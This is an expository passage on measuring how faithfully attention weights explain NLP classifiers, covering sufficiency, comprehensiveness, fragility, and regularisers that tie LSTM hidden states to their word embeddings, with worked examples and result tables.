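DeYoung and colleagues take the words themselves as the unit to be removed. Their benchmark, *ERASER* (2019), collects datasets for tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering, in which human annotators have marked the passages that support each answer. These passages serve to test plausibility. For faithfulness, the benchmark has two measures that need no human judgement. Let $R$ be a rationale, a set of words that an explanation picks out as important, for instance the 10% with the highest attention weights. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the full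 text $x$. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x^{\setminus R})$$

where $x^{R}$ contains only the rationale and $x^{\setminus R}$ contains everything else. Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the rationale alone nearly reproduces the prediction. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the prediction suffers without the rationale. The same class counts throughout, even if the shortened text would lead the model to choose another.

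In a made-up example, a classifier gives "the jokes are dull and not funny" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and two explanations each pick out a single word.

| Rationale | Rationale alone | Text without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "not" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

"Dull" is the better explanation by sufficiency, since it supports a negative verdict on its own. "Not" is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it leaves a text that calls the jokes both dull and funny. Both results describe the model correctly, so a developer who reports only one measure has partly decided which explanation will look better.

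Such reversals can occur with other sentences too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of three measures, sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that an explanation's scores predict and the actual change when the input is disturbed.

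Deleting words also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. A classifier trained on film reviews of 179 words may have had no training examples that consist only of "dull" or have gaps in their grammar. Its output on such a text may reflect how it extrapolates rather than how it used the word in the original. Recurrent networks pose a further difficulty because each deletion changes the hidden states of the remaining words.

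Some researchers randomly set entries of each word's embedding to zero instead of removing the word. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) reports these "soft" measures, which come from earlier work by Zhao and Aletras, alongside the ordinary ones. For soft sufficiency, the probability of keeping an entry equals the word's importance score, and for soft comprehensiveness it equals one minus the score. This avoids gaps in the text, but a classifier trained on complete embeddings was not trained on partly zeroed ones either. The size of the scores also now determines how much of each embedding is kept. On a long text most attention weights are tiny, so a soft sufficiency test that used them unscaled would erase nearly everything.

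### Fragility

The fragility of a model is the amount by which its predictions worsen when its attention weights are shuffled or made uniform. It reuses the changes that Jain and Wallace, and others, made to the weights, but measures the effect over a whole test set:

$$\Delta F_1 = F_1^{\text{trained}} - F_1^{\text{changed}}$$

Tutek and Šnajder regard fragility as a point in favour of interpretability, because it suggests that fewer sets of weights are compatible with the model's decisions. The table below gives their results for the base model in F1 points. Lengths are in tokens, and the F1 column is for additive attention.

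| Dataset | Length | F1 | Additive: uniform, shuffled | Dot-product: uniform, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17 | 84.2 | 2.8, 5.0 | 2.6, 6.5 |
| AG News | 31 | 95.9 | 2.3, 3.9 | 2.3, 3.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 164 | 90.9 | 9.8, 14.1 | 35.2, 36.8 |
| IMDB | 234 | 88.3 | 10.0, 13.4 | 18.6, 22.9 |
| Anemia | 1,927 | 92.4 | 21.6, 22.4 | 10.2, 14.4 |

F1 registers a change only when a prediction crosses the boundary between the classes. Tutek (2022), in *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling*, therefore adds the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of the positive class and the true label, which is 0 or 1:

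$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat y_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \Delta\text{BS} = \text{BS}^{\text{changed}} - \text{BS}^{\text{trained}}$$

A lower Brier score is better, so fragility appears as an increase in the score. The thesis prints the subtraction in the opposite order, which would make an increase negative, although the stated aim is to maximise the increase. If shuffling lowers the predicted probability that a positive review is positive from 0.95 to 0.60, the predicted label and the F1 score stay the same, but the review's contribution to the Brier score rises from 0.0025 to 0.16.

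F1 is also a flawed measure here because it treats the two classes differently. Suppose the classes are equally common and new weights make the model predict the same class for every example. F1 is 0.67 if that class is positive and 0 if it is negative, although the model is equally useless in both cases. This makes very large drops hard to compare, including the fall to zero on Diabetes. The Brier score avoids this problem but still depends on the labels. When a model is confidently wrong, shuffling its weights can improve the score, even though the weights clearly mattered. The average TVD between the old and new predictions would measure the weights' influence more directly.

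#### Why longer texts look more fragile

With additive attention, the drops in the table are broadly larger for longer texts. Tutek explains that uniform attention gives every word in a text of $T$ words a weight of $1/T$, so a decisive word gets a quarter of the weight in a text of four words but less than 1% in a text of 179. Unless the number of informative words grows with the length of the text, the prediction is based on less and less useful information.

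Suppose one word has a per-token logit of −4, all the others have 0.05, and the trained model puts 0.85 of its attention weight on the word with −4. The probability of a positive review is then about 0.03 at any length. With uniform weights, it rises to 0.28 for a text of 4 words, 0.46 for 19 and 0.51 for 179. The prediction changes from negative to positive once the text has more than 81 words. Shuffling the weights has a similar effect, since the largest weight stays on the decisive word with probability $1/T$ in a text of $T$ words.

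In this example, the heat map is equally informative at every length, but only the long texts count as fragile. A comparison between SST and IMDB is therefore weak evidence about which model has the more faithful weights. Factors other than length also affect fragility, since with dot-product attention, Anemia has smaller drops than IMDB even though its texts are by far the longest. It is safest to compare fragility between models trained on the same dataset.

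In a preliminary experiment, Tutek and Šnajder tested uniform attention weights in base models with more LSTM layers. On IMDB, uniform weights lowered F1 by 10.0 points with one layer, 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three, while the original F1 stayed between 88.3 and 88.5. This is the expected result if each additional recurrent layer spreads information more evenly across positions.

#### A fragile model with a misleading heat map

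Even on a single dataset, fragility does not guarantee faithfulness. A recurrent network could encode only the previous word in each hidden state. In "a dreadful little film", the hidden state at "little" would then hold the information about "dreadful". A well-trained attention layer would give that position a high weight, say 0.85, and the heat map would shade "little" even though the prediction depends on "dreadful".

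| Position | a | dreadful | little | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word encoded in the hidden state | none | a | dreadful | little |
| Per-token logit | 0.0 | 0.1 | −4.0 | 0.0 |
| Attention weight | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The final logit is about −3.4, which gives a probability of 0.03. Swapping the attention weights of "little" and "film" raises the probability to 0.45. This model's predictions are as sensitive to such swaps as those of a model whose hidden states match their words, but its heat map highlights the wrong word in every text.

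The example is artificial but not absurd. Serrano and Smith cite work on machine translation by Koehn and Knowles (2017), who found that recurrent encoders can shift information between positions, so that attention falls one word away from where people expect it.

Other tests that act only on the attention layer also fail to detect the error. A search for alternative weights would find none far from the original, because no other position can replace "little". Erasing weights in order of attention would change the decision after one step, the best possible result. Only tests that change the words detect the error. Deleting "little" leaves "a dreadful film", where the attention moves to "film" and the prediction stays negative, so leave-one-out importance and comprehensiveness are both close to zero. If "little" is the whole text, its hidden state encodes nothing, the probability is 0.5, and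 sufficiency is poor.

A model can also have informative weights without being fragile. If a review consists almost entirely of strongly negative words, the model will confidently predict a negative label however attention is distributed, and highlighting those words is still correct. Fragility helps detect hidden states that have become interchangeable, but it has to be combined with a test that links the hidden states to their words.

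### Human judgement as the standard

Tutek and Šnajder define faithfulness by what a human reader considers relevant. By this definition, the shifted heat map would be unfaithful, because nobody thinks "little" makes the review negative. But the definition gives the wrong answer whenever a model has learned something people would not approve of.

Suppose a classifier has learned that one director's films get bad reviews and relies on the director's name. Under this definition, a heat map that shades the name would fail, even though it is faithful and would reveal the fault, while one that shades "dreadful" would pass, even though the model didn't use that word. The definition therefore favors explanations that hide a model's mistakes, when people often want an explanation in order to find them. Serrano and Smith are more careful, saying that an explanation can be faithful even when the model's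 answer is wrong.

Tutek distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility and uses SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, to show why the distinction is useful. The people who wrote the SNLI examples often produced contradictions by adding a negation, so models learned to treat negation itself as a sign of contradiction. A faithful explanation would show this, and readers would recognise the problem because the explanation was implausible. The thesis therefore measures faithfulness through changes to the attention weights, and plausibility through the share of attention on words from a list of opinion words.

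Checking whether attention weights agree with human judgments of which words matter is a sensible test when the label depends on known words and the model has little else to use. Otherwise, a high score may mean that the weights are faithful and the model reasons well, or only that the weights look right to people.

### Uses and criticisms in 2025 and 2026

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are still commonly used, mostly with explanations computed after training for transformer models. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to language models with some attention layers removed. It uses the top 10 to 50% of tokens as ranked by LIME and SHAP, on 200 texts per dataset.

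The metrics' names vary less between papers than their formulas do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the predicted class changes or stays the same, so higher sufficiency is better. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls comprehensiveness "sensitivity". The text of *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes sufficiency as the effect of removing the top words, but its formula keeps only those words. A sufficiency score is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

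El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, show that sufficiency can change while comprehensiveness hardly does. They trained a transformer to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involves, with and without a regulariser intended to reduce stereotyping. Over five random seeds, the regulariser had no reliable effect on F1 or fairness. However, sufficiency for SHAP explanations worsened from 0.128 to 0.170 when only the top 5% of tokens were kept, while comprehensiveness hardly changed. A control version with randomly paired words had the same effect on sufficiency, so the penalty's general form caused the change, not its content.

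It is less clear that the explanations became less faithful. In the unregularised model, sufficiency was 0.129 with 1% of the tokens and 0.128 with 10%. For a text at the model's limit of 512 tokens, keeping about 50 tokens gave almost the same score as keeping about 5. The score seems to depend mainly on the masking of the rest of the document, and the regulariser may have changed how the model handles heavily masked texts. El Kacemi and colleagues leave open whether the model's reasoning changed, and call for a check with measures that don't rely on masking.

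A model can also raise its score by treating complete and altered texts differently. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector that recognises which kind of text the benchmark has supplied, so the system can answer complete texts as before and change its answers only on altered ones. On a dataset of medical evidence, this raised comprehensiveness for attention from 0.13 to 0.61 while F1 stayed at 58.2. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the same trick, so a meaningless explanation scored far higher than attention weights did without it. Ordinary classifiers contain no such detector, but the result shows that these scores depend on how a model responds to altered texts, which normal use never tests.

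#### Conflicting measures

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) address the conflicts between measures by seeking an explanation that is best on all of them. They express ten measures in one notation and prove that a single set of importance scores would be optimal on all ten, provided some set of scores correlates as strongly as possible with the effect of removing words, whichever groups of words are compared. They then train a network to approximate such scores, and it achieves the best overall results on 12 tasks.

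The proviso is strong. In "the jokes are dull and not funny", deleting "not" has a larger effect than deleting "dull", so "not" needs the higher score. But if "funny" is also deleted, "dull" needs the higher score, because deleting "not" and "funny" leaves a negative verdict, while deleting "dull" and "funny" leaves little sign of sentiment. One score per word cannot satisfy both comparisons, so this sentence has no ideal explanation. Attention weights have the same limit because they also give each word one number.

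Shanklin and colleagues accept the disagreement and ask what would justify choosing one measure over another. They describe each measure by the comparisons it makes, the model response it counts as favourable, and how it combines the results. The general requirement that an explanation reflect the model does not settle these choices, so a developer has to justify them by what the explanation is for. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons.

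Choosing a faithfulness test for attention first requires deciding what the heat map is meant to show. Comprehensiveness is relevant if the map is meant to show which words would change the prediction if removed, and sufficiency is relevant if it is meant to show which words would be enough for the prediction. If the map is meant to show only how the decoder depends on the hidden states, erasure and fragility are the right tests, but the shading should then not be presented as a fact about words.

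*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists another test, which checks whether the importance scores add up to the difference between the output and a reference output. Explanation methods that guarantee this sum pass trivially. For example, the products $\alpha_t z_t$ always add up to the final logit, but in the network with shifted hidden states they would still attribute the effect of "dreadful" to "little".

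#### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes a definition with two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires an explanation's scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change under specified interventions. This would rule out the shifted heat map if its shading is read as a prediction about deleting words. Validity requires that the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way, which addresses the objection that half-empty texts are unlike the training data. The paper's 8-billion-parameter language model learns by filling in masked words, with anything from none to all of the text hidden, so it has a trained response to a missing word.

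In the recurrent classifier, attention weights can meet the agreement condition for erasing one hidden state only when combined with the per-token logits in the formula $\alpha_t(z-z_t)/(1-\alpha_t)$. Deleting a word has no comparable formula because it also changes the other hidden states.

The base model also fails the validity condition for word deletion because it was trained only on complete texts. A developer could retrain it on reviews with randomly masked words to make its response to a missing word more meaningful. But a good result for the retrained classifier would not show that the original model's heat maps are faithful.

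## Keeping hidden states close to their input words

Retraining can also change the hidden states so that each one carries more information about its own input word. Tutek and Šnajder tried this after attributing the problem with attention weights to the training loss, which only compares the predicted class with the label. The loss would be just as low if the hidden state at "waste" contained nothing about "waste", provided that another hidden state supplied the evidence. They concede that a network doesn't need to retain its input just to output the right class. It needs to do so only if people will read a weight on a hidden state as a weight on a word.

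### How a hidden state loses its word

Tutek distinguishes two faults. In lateral information leakage, information from neighbouring positions outweighs information from the word itself. In vertical information blockage, the network's gates erase the word's information before it reaches the hidden state.

The LSTM equations allow both blockage and leakage. Suppose one entry of the cell is −2 after "dreadful", and the next word, "little", proposes a value of 0.5. If the gates are $f_t = 0.98$ and $i_t = 0.02$, the new entry is 0.98 × (−2) + 0.02 × 0.5 = −1.95. The gates have blocked "little" almost completely, so the entry stays close to its value after "dreadful". If $i_t$ is 0.9 instead, the new entry is −1.51. "Little" now affects the entry, but the older content still outweighs it, so there is leakage without blockage.

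Leaving a word out of its hidden state can be harmless. If the output gate $o_t$ is near zero, the hidden state contains neither the word nor its context, which is a sensible way to encode a word that doesn't matter. A heat map becomes misleading when the hidden state contains context instead of the word, because the weight shown on "little" may then be a weight on "dreadful".

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) provide independent evidence that hidden states are strongly influenced by context. They measured how strongly each word's embedding influences the length of each hidden-state vector, and calculated how evenly this influence is spread over the text. Their measure, a normalised entropy, is 0 if a single word has all the influence and 1 if every word has the same influence. For bidirectional LSTMs, it averaged 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on 20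 Newsgroups and 0.93 on SST. In a 19-word sentence, 0.93 corresponds to an even spread over about 15 words, and in a 179-word review, 0.71 corresponds to about 40. The measure misses any influence on a vector's direction, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that each hidden state mainly represents its own word.

Meister and colleagues also replaced the softmax with a function that can set attention weights to exactly zero, which produces heat maps with only a few shaded words. This evidently didn't tie the hidden states more closely to their input words, since the influence on each hidden state remained about as spread out as before. On IMDB, the correlation between the attention weights and the importance of the words fell as the weights became sparser.

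### Four remedies

Tutek and Šnajder tested four changes to the base model. Let $r_t$ be the output of the bidirectional LSTM at position $t$, which in the base model is the hidden state itself. The two simplest remedies put the embedding directly into the hidden state, either by concatenating the two vectors or by adding them, which makes a residual connection:

$$h_t^{\text{cat}} = [\,r_t\,;\,e_t\,] \qquad\qquad h_t^{\text{res}} = r_t + e_t$$

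Tutek and Šnajder treat these two as baselines, since both guarantee that the embedding is present. Neither changes the training loss.

Tying leaves the architecture alone and adds a penalty on the distance between each hidden state and the embedding of its word:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert_2^2$$

The number $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Tutek and Šnajder tried values from 1 to 30. The two vectors must have the same length, so the left-to-right network has to reproduce the first 150 entries of the embedding and the right-to-left network the other 150. In Tutek's later experiments, the embeddings stay fixed during training so that the network can't reduce the penalty by moving them towards the hidden states.

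Making every $h_t$ equal to $e_t$ would defeat the purpose of the LSTM. The classifier would then rely on a weighted average of context-free word vectors, and "good" would have the same hidden state after "not" as after "very". Training therefore balances the penalty against the classification loss, so the network can keep context where doing so lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the penalty.

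The fourth remedy adds masked-word prediction, a task familiar from the training of BERT. The procedure selects 15% of the words at random. It hides most of them behind a mask symbol, replaces some with random words and leaves the others as they are. The same LSTM reads the altered text, and its hidden states $\tilde h_t$ must identify the original words at the set of selected positions $M$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \eta \sum_{t \in M} \ln \big[\mathrm{softmax}(E\,\tilde h_t)\big]_{x_t}$$

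The matrix $E$ contains the embedding of every word in the vocabulary, so the network predicts the word whose embedding has the largest dot product with the hidden state. Tutek and Šnajder keep $E$ fixed and add no other parameters to the prediction step, because a flexible prediction layer might recover the words without the hidden states resembling their embeddings. They adjust $\eta$ to the length of the texts, since a long text has more masked words and its extra loss could outweigh the classification loss.

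### Changing the weights of the regularised models

The table gives average F1 scores over five runs with additive attention. The numbers in brackets are the points lost when Tutek and Šnajder made the trained weights uniform and when they shuffled them.

| Dataset | Base | Tying | Concatenation | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (2.8, 5.0) | 83.5 (7.0, 18.0) | 83.7 (1.9, 4.7) | 82.8 (5.9, 15.6) |
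| AG News | 95.9 (2.3, 3.9) | 95.0 (3.3, 14.6) | 95.9 (1.5, 2.6) | 95.2 (1.5, 6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (9.8, 14.1) | 91.4 (39.7, 43.2) | 91.3 (25.0, 28.2) | 91.5 (76.3, 66.0) |
| IMDB | 88.3 (10.0, 13.4) | 87.1 (56.2, 43.3) | 88.3 (10.2, 14.0) | 87.5 (22.8, 26.5) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (21.6, 22.4) | 91.3 (31.4, 27.6) | 92.8 (19.3, 22.2) | 89.7 (35.0, 37.7) |

On IMDB, uniform weights lowered F1 by 10.0 points in the base model and 56.2 in the tied model, while tying lowered the original F1 by only 1.2 points. On SST, uniform weights lowered F1 by 2.8 points in the base model and 7.0 in the tied model, and tying lowered the original F1 by 0.7 points. The concatenation model was about as fragile as the base model on every dataset except 20 Newsgroups.

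On the two datasets with short texts, the effect of tying hidden states to their input words is clearer when the attention weights are shuffled than when they are made uniform. In a short text, uniform weights still give a decisive word a noticeable share of the attention, while shuffling usually leaves it with very little.

The 56.2-point drop brings the tied model's F1 down to 30.9, below the roughly 50 that random guessing would achieve on a balanced dataset, so the model must have rated most positive reviews negative. This can happen when hundreds of per-token logits lie near zero, because their plain average is then also near zero and a small offset shared by all texts decides most of the predictions. Because F1 treats the two classes differently, an offset towards the positive class would have lowered F1 by only about 20 points. That would still be twice the base model's loss, but a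 much less dramatic contrast. With dot-product attention, the tied model lost all of its 91.0 points on Anemia, a similarly one-sided result.

Dot-product attention gives similar results on most datasets. On 20 Newsgroups, however, the base model already lost 35.2 points under uniform attention weights, and tying increased the loss only to 37.0 points. Tying makes little difference when the base model is already this sensitive to its attention weights.

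Tutek and Šnajder also repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary test on the model trained with masked words. For a given change in attention, the adversaries' predictions differed more from the original predictions than they did with the base model, except for one outlier on Diabetes. They report that the other remedies gave similar results.

### Why uniform weights do more damage after training

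A network trained with uniform attention can classify film reviews almost as accurately as one with learned attention, so a loss of 56.2 points does not show that the task requires uneven attention. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) found that accuracy on IMDB fell by 0.8 points when networks were trained and tested with uniform weights, and by 6.3 when they received uniform weights only at test time. On Yelp, the losses were 0.5 and 6.3 points. Random weights had much the same effect, lowering accuracy on IMDB by 0.6 points when the network also trained with them and by 6.4 when it did not. SST was an exception, with losses of about one point either way.

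Vashishth and colleagues explain that a network becomes robust to altered weights if it trains with them. The gradient of the loss shows how. With the other hidden states held fixed, and with $y$ as the true label, it is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}}{\partial h_t} = \alpha_t\,(\hat y - y)\left[\,w + (z_t - z)\,\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial h_t}\right]$$

The whole expression is proportional to $\alpha_t$, so a position with an attention weight of 0.001 gets almost no direct correction during training, and its per-token logit can be wrong without noticeably affecting the loss. Training still shapes its hidden state indirectly, because all positions share the LSTM's parameters. But replacing the learned weights with uniform ones after training gives such positions as much influence as the one the model relied on. Training with uniform weights avoids this problem because every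 position then has a weight of $1/T$.

Tying adds a second term to the gradient, $2\delta(h_t - e_t)/T$, which does not depend on the attention weight. It pulls hidden states that receive little attention towards their embeddings. A neutral word such as "the" is common in both classes, so its embedding does little to push the decoder towards either. Many positions in the tied model therefore contribute almost nothing to a plain average, which makes the model fragile when uniform weights replace the learned ones. A tied model trained with uniform weights would probably do far better than 30.9, as Sun and Lu's classifiers did with nearly equal weights.

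### Retaining the word is not enough

Fragility cannot show whether a hidden state matches its own word, as the example of the network with shifted states made clear. Tutek and Šnajder therefore estimated the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states. They chose 1,000 words from the vocabulary, collected up to a million occurrences of them, and sorted the embeddings and the hidden states separately into 1,000 clusters each. With $a$ for the cluster of the embedding and $c$ for the cluster of the hidden state,

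$$I = \sum_{a,c} p(a,c)\,\ln\frac{p(a,c)}{p(a)\,p(c)}$$

The result is 0 if a hidden state's cluster gives no information about the input word, and rises as the cluster identifies the word better. The network with shifted states would score poorly because its hidden state at "little" identifies "dreadful" instead.

For a second measure, Tutek and Šnajder took the texts that the model classifies correctly, converted each position's logit into a probability of the correct class, and averaged over the positions. If most words are neutral, this average should not be far above 0.5. A much higher value means that positions with neutral words could produce the correct classification by themselves.

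The next table shows results for additive attention. Each cell gives the mutual information for the 1,000 most frequent words, followed by the average per-token probability. Concatenation makes the hidden state longer than the embedding, so Tutek and Šnajder could not compute a comparable mutual information for it and used the residual connection instead.

| Dataset | Base | Residual | Tying | Masked words |
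|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 2.32; 0.712 | 5.06; 0.685 | 4.87; 0.586 | 3.66; 0.630 |
| AG News | 1.94; 0.887 | 5.47; 0.822 | 4.08; 0.615 | 3.85; 0.695 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.57; 0.811 | 4.35; 0.551 | 3.99; 0.577 | 3.68; 0.514 |
| IMDB | 2.46; 0.625 | 5.00; 0.609 | 5.19; 0.533 | 3.73; 0.562 |
| Anemia | 3.71; 0.568 | 5.25; 0.547 | 4.24; 0.531 | 4.02; 0.515 |

All the remedies raise mutual information, and the residual connection raises it most on every dataset except IMDB. The top ranking is the same for a random sample of words. But the residual connection hardly changes the per-token probability. On AG News, it more than doubles the mutual information but lowers the probability only from 0.887 to 0.822. Tying gives less mutual information on that dataset but lowers the probability to 0.615. With dot-product attention, the residual model's per-token probability is higher than the base model's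 on four of the five datasets.

Tutek and Šnajder do not dwell on this contrast, though it says a good deal about their diagnosis. With a residual connection, the per-token logit has a part from the word and a part from the LSTM:

$$z_t = w^\top e_t + w^\top r_t + b$$

Nothing limits the size of the second part, the LSTM's output. In "a dreadful little film", the embedding of "film" might contribute −0.2 to the logit and the LSTM's output −2.9, with $b = 0$. The connection lets the hidden state identify the word "film", but the state's logit of −3.1 still comes almost entirely from "dreadful". Moving the attention to "film" would therefore leave the prediction nearly unchanged, as in the base model.

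Tying acts on both faults because it limits how far the hidden state can move from the embedding in any direction. It follows that

$$\big|\,z_t - (w^\top e_t + b)\,\big| \;\le\; \lVert w \rVert\,\lVert h_t - e_t \rVert$$

The term in brackets is a score that depends only on the word. The more closely the hidden state is tied to its input word, the less context can move the per-token logit away from that score. But the bound also contains the length of $w$, so a decoder with large weights could still turn a small deviation into a large logit. A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that there is no leakage, and the per-token logits are worth inspecting too.

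The only exception is 20 Newsgroups with additive attention. There the residual connection reduced the probability from 0.811 to 0.551, and this was the only additive-attention model that concatenation made much more fragile. Neither change was as large with dot-product attention. Giving the decoder direct access to the embeddings can evidently lead a network to rely on them, but it does not do so reliably.

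Tutek and Šnajder prefer models with lower per-token probabilities, provided that classification doesn't suffer, but this makes sense only down to about 0.5. The masked-word model with dot-product attention averaged 0.482 on 20 Newsgroups, so its typical position leaned slightly towards the wrong class. Long texts also tend to have averages near 0.5 because they contain more neutral words, so the base model's 0.568 on Anemia leaves little room for improvement.

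In the SST sentence where the base model's predictions at most positions nearly match its overall prediction, the tied model keeps its predictions for neutral words close to 0.5. Another sentence recommends a film to people who like "difficult" films, and every model, regularised or not, rated it negative because of that word. A heat map that shaded "difficult" would help a reader see what the model relied on and why it was wrong.

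When the model is unsure of a text, the base and regularised versions have similar per-token probabilities. Tutek and Šnajder infer that leakage happens only when the model is confident. But if an uncertain prediction leaked into every hidden state, the per-token probabilities would also be near 0.5, as they are for neutral words. The plots cannot distinguish these two cases, so they may fail to show leakage in uncertain texts.

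### More layers, more mixing

It is harder for the remedies to keep hidden states close to their input words in deeper networks. Tutek and Šnajder added LSTM layers but kept the settings they had chosen for one layer. The table shows how many F1 points models with one, two and three layers lost under uniform additive attention.

| Dataset | Base | Tying |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 2.8, 1.0, 0.7 | 7.0, 3.7, 2.7 |
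| AG News | 2.3, 0.3, 0.0 | 3.3, 3.7, 2.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 9.8, 0.9, 0.0 | 39.7, 17.5, 30.3 |
| IMDB | 10.0, 3.1, 1.2 | 56.2, 51.2, 7.6 |

Base models became more robust with each added layer on all four datasets. The three-layer base model on 20 Newsgroups lost no F1 even when its attention weights were shuffled, so its heat maps could have had almost any pattern without visibly affecting F1. Tied models remained more fragile than base models, but the gap usually shrank as depth increased. However, models trained with masked words lost 14.5 points on IMDB with two layers and 87.1 points, all the F1 they had, with three. Tutek and Šnajder advise treating these results with caution until someone has tuned the penalties for each depth.

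### The larger study of 2022

Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability*, extended the experiments to three kinds of recurrent network with one to three layers each. Besides the LSTM, they used the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has gates but fewer parameters than the LSTM, and the plain recurrent network (RNN), which has no gates. They dropped the Diabetes dataset and kept the other five. Tutek's thesis describes the methods and results in detail.

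It also varies the penalty, which now connects the hidden states of the top layer $L$ to the embeddings:

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert h_t^{(L)} - e_t \big\rVert_p^p, \qquad p = 1 \text{ or } 2$$

With $p=2$ this is the original tying, which pulls hardest on the entries that differ most. With $p=1$ the pull on an entry stays constant as the gap closes, so many entries may match closely while a few remain far apart. The elastic version combines the two.

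Averaged over datasets and models, regularisation lowered the F1 of models with altered weights by a further 0.14, or 14 points on the scale used above. It raised their Brier score, which is less distorted when predictions collapse to one class, by 0.07. The article's abstract attributes these averages to tying, but the thesis attributes them to regularisation techniques in general. The averages combine datasets whose average text lengths range from 17 to 1,940 words, and the changes were smallest on the two datasets with the shortest texts.

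Plain recurrent networks leaked less than LSTMs and GRUs even without a penalty. Tutek attributes this to plain networks converging less well and therefore overfitting more slowly. Another possible explanation is that a plain network, which computes $h_t = \tanh(W e_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$, has no gate that could shut out the current word or preserve old content unchanged. The gates that help an LSTM remember over long distances also let it copy a classification decision from one position to the next.

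Masked-word prediction performed worse than its best 2020 scores had suggested. It increased fragility somewhat less than the other techniques, and its effect on mutual information was inconsistent and varied widely between runs. Tying improved mutual information on every dataset, with very little variation. One likely reason is that the LSTM can identify a masked word only from its context, so masked-word prediction rewards it for moving information between positions as well as for moving each hidden state towards its own word's embedding, while tying rewards only the latter.

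### Attention on opinion words

To test plausibility, Tutek measured how much attention falls on words from an opinion lexicon, a list of about 6,800 words people have marked as positive or negative. The test covers the two sentiment datasets, SST and IMDB, and averages over five runs and all network types and depths. For each model, the thesis gives attention totals that add up to about 32, the number of texts in a batch. Dividing the total for listed words by this sum gives their share of attention.

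| Model | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 24.9% | 26.4% |
| Concatenation | 33.9% | 38.1% |
| Tying, $p=1$ | 38.5% | 44.5% |
| Tying, $p=2$ | 37.7% | 46.3% |
| Tying, elastic | 38.3% | 45.0% |
| Masked words | 32.3% | 46.0% |

The 2022 article reports that tying increased attention on salient words by 53.6% on average. In the thesis, the increase is between 51% and 54% on SST and between 68% and 75% on IMDB, so the published average is close to the result for SST alone. The results for the three forms of tying differ too little to favour any of them.

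Concatenating each word's embedding with its LSTM state moved a good deal of attention to opinion words, but in the 2020 experiments it left models on these two datasets about as robust to altered weights as before. The attention layer can easily recognise a word like "dreadful" from its embedding, while the LSTM's half of the hidden state still spreads its sentiment over the neighbouring words. The resulting heat map looks better to readers, but the prediction depends no more on the attention weights than it did before.

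The lexicon is also a rough standard. It treats every unlisted word as neutral, including words that express an opinion mainly in the context of films, and Tutek suspects that these account for much of the attention on supposedly neutral words. It also ignores context, so a model that gave all its weight to "difficult" in the SST example would get a perfect score while misreading the sentence. The test supports the claim that tied models produce more convincing sentiment heat maps, but it cannot be applied to hockey posts or discharge summaries.

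### Later work on the same diagnosis

No independent group seems to have replicated the tying experiments. The closest follow-up, by Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), shares two authors with the original work. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* tested whether tying also makes explanations computed after training agree with one another. It compared four methods, including integrated gradients, which adds up a word's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. It measured agreement with Pearson's correlation, which depends on the size of the scores and so penalises shuffled ranks among unimportant words less than Kendall's $\tau$ does.

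In the bidirectional LSTM with additive attention, tying raised the average correlation from 0.65 to 0.86 on SST, from 0.72 to 0.80 on IMDB, and from 0.52 to 0.93 on a dataset of questions about people or other entities. The correlation also rose on all four datasets for DistilBERT, a small transformer. F1 stayed at 0.78 on SST but fell from 0.89 to 0.86 on IMDB. Jukić and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that lowered F1 on validation data by no more than three points, so a milder penalty might reduce F1 less.

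Jukić and colleagues infer that explanations disagree and attention is unfaithful for the same reason: hidden states mix information from many words. The results fit this view but don't establish it. Tying brings a classifier closer to a linear function of its embeddings, and several of the four explanation methods give identical scores for a linear function. Some of the added agreement may therefore come from the model being simpler, regardless of its attention weights, which were not among the four methods. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if most of the methods are close to the truth, which nobody can verify without knowing how important each word really was.

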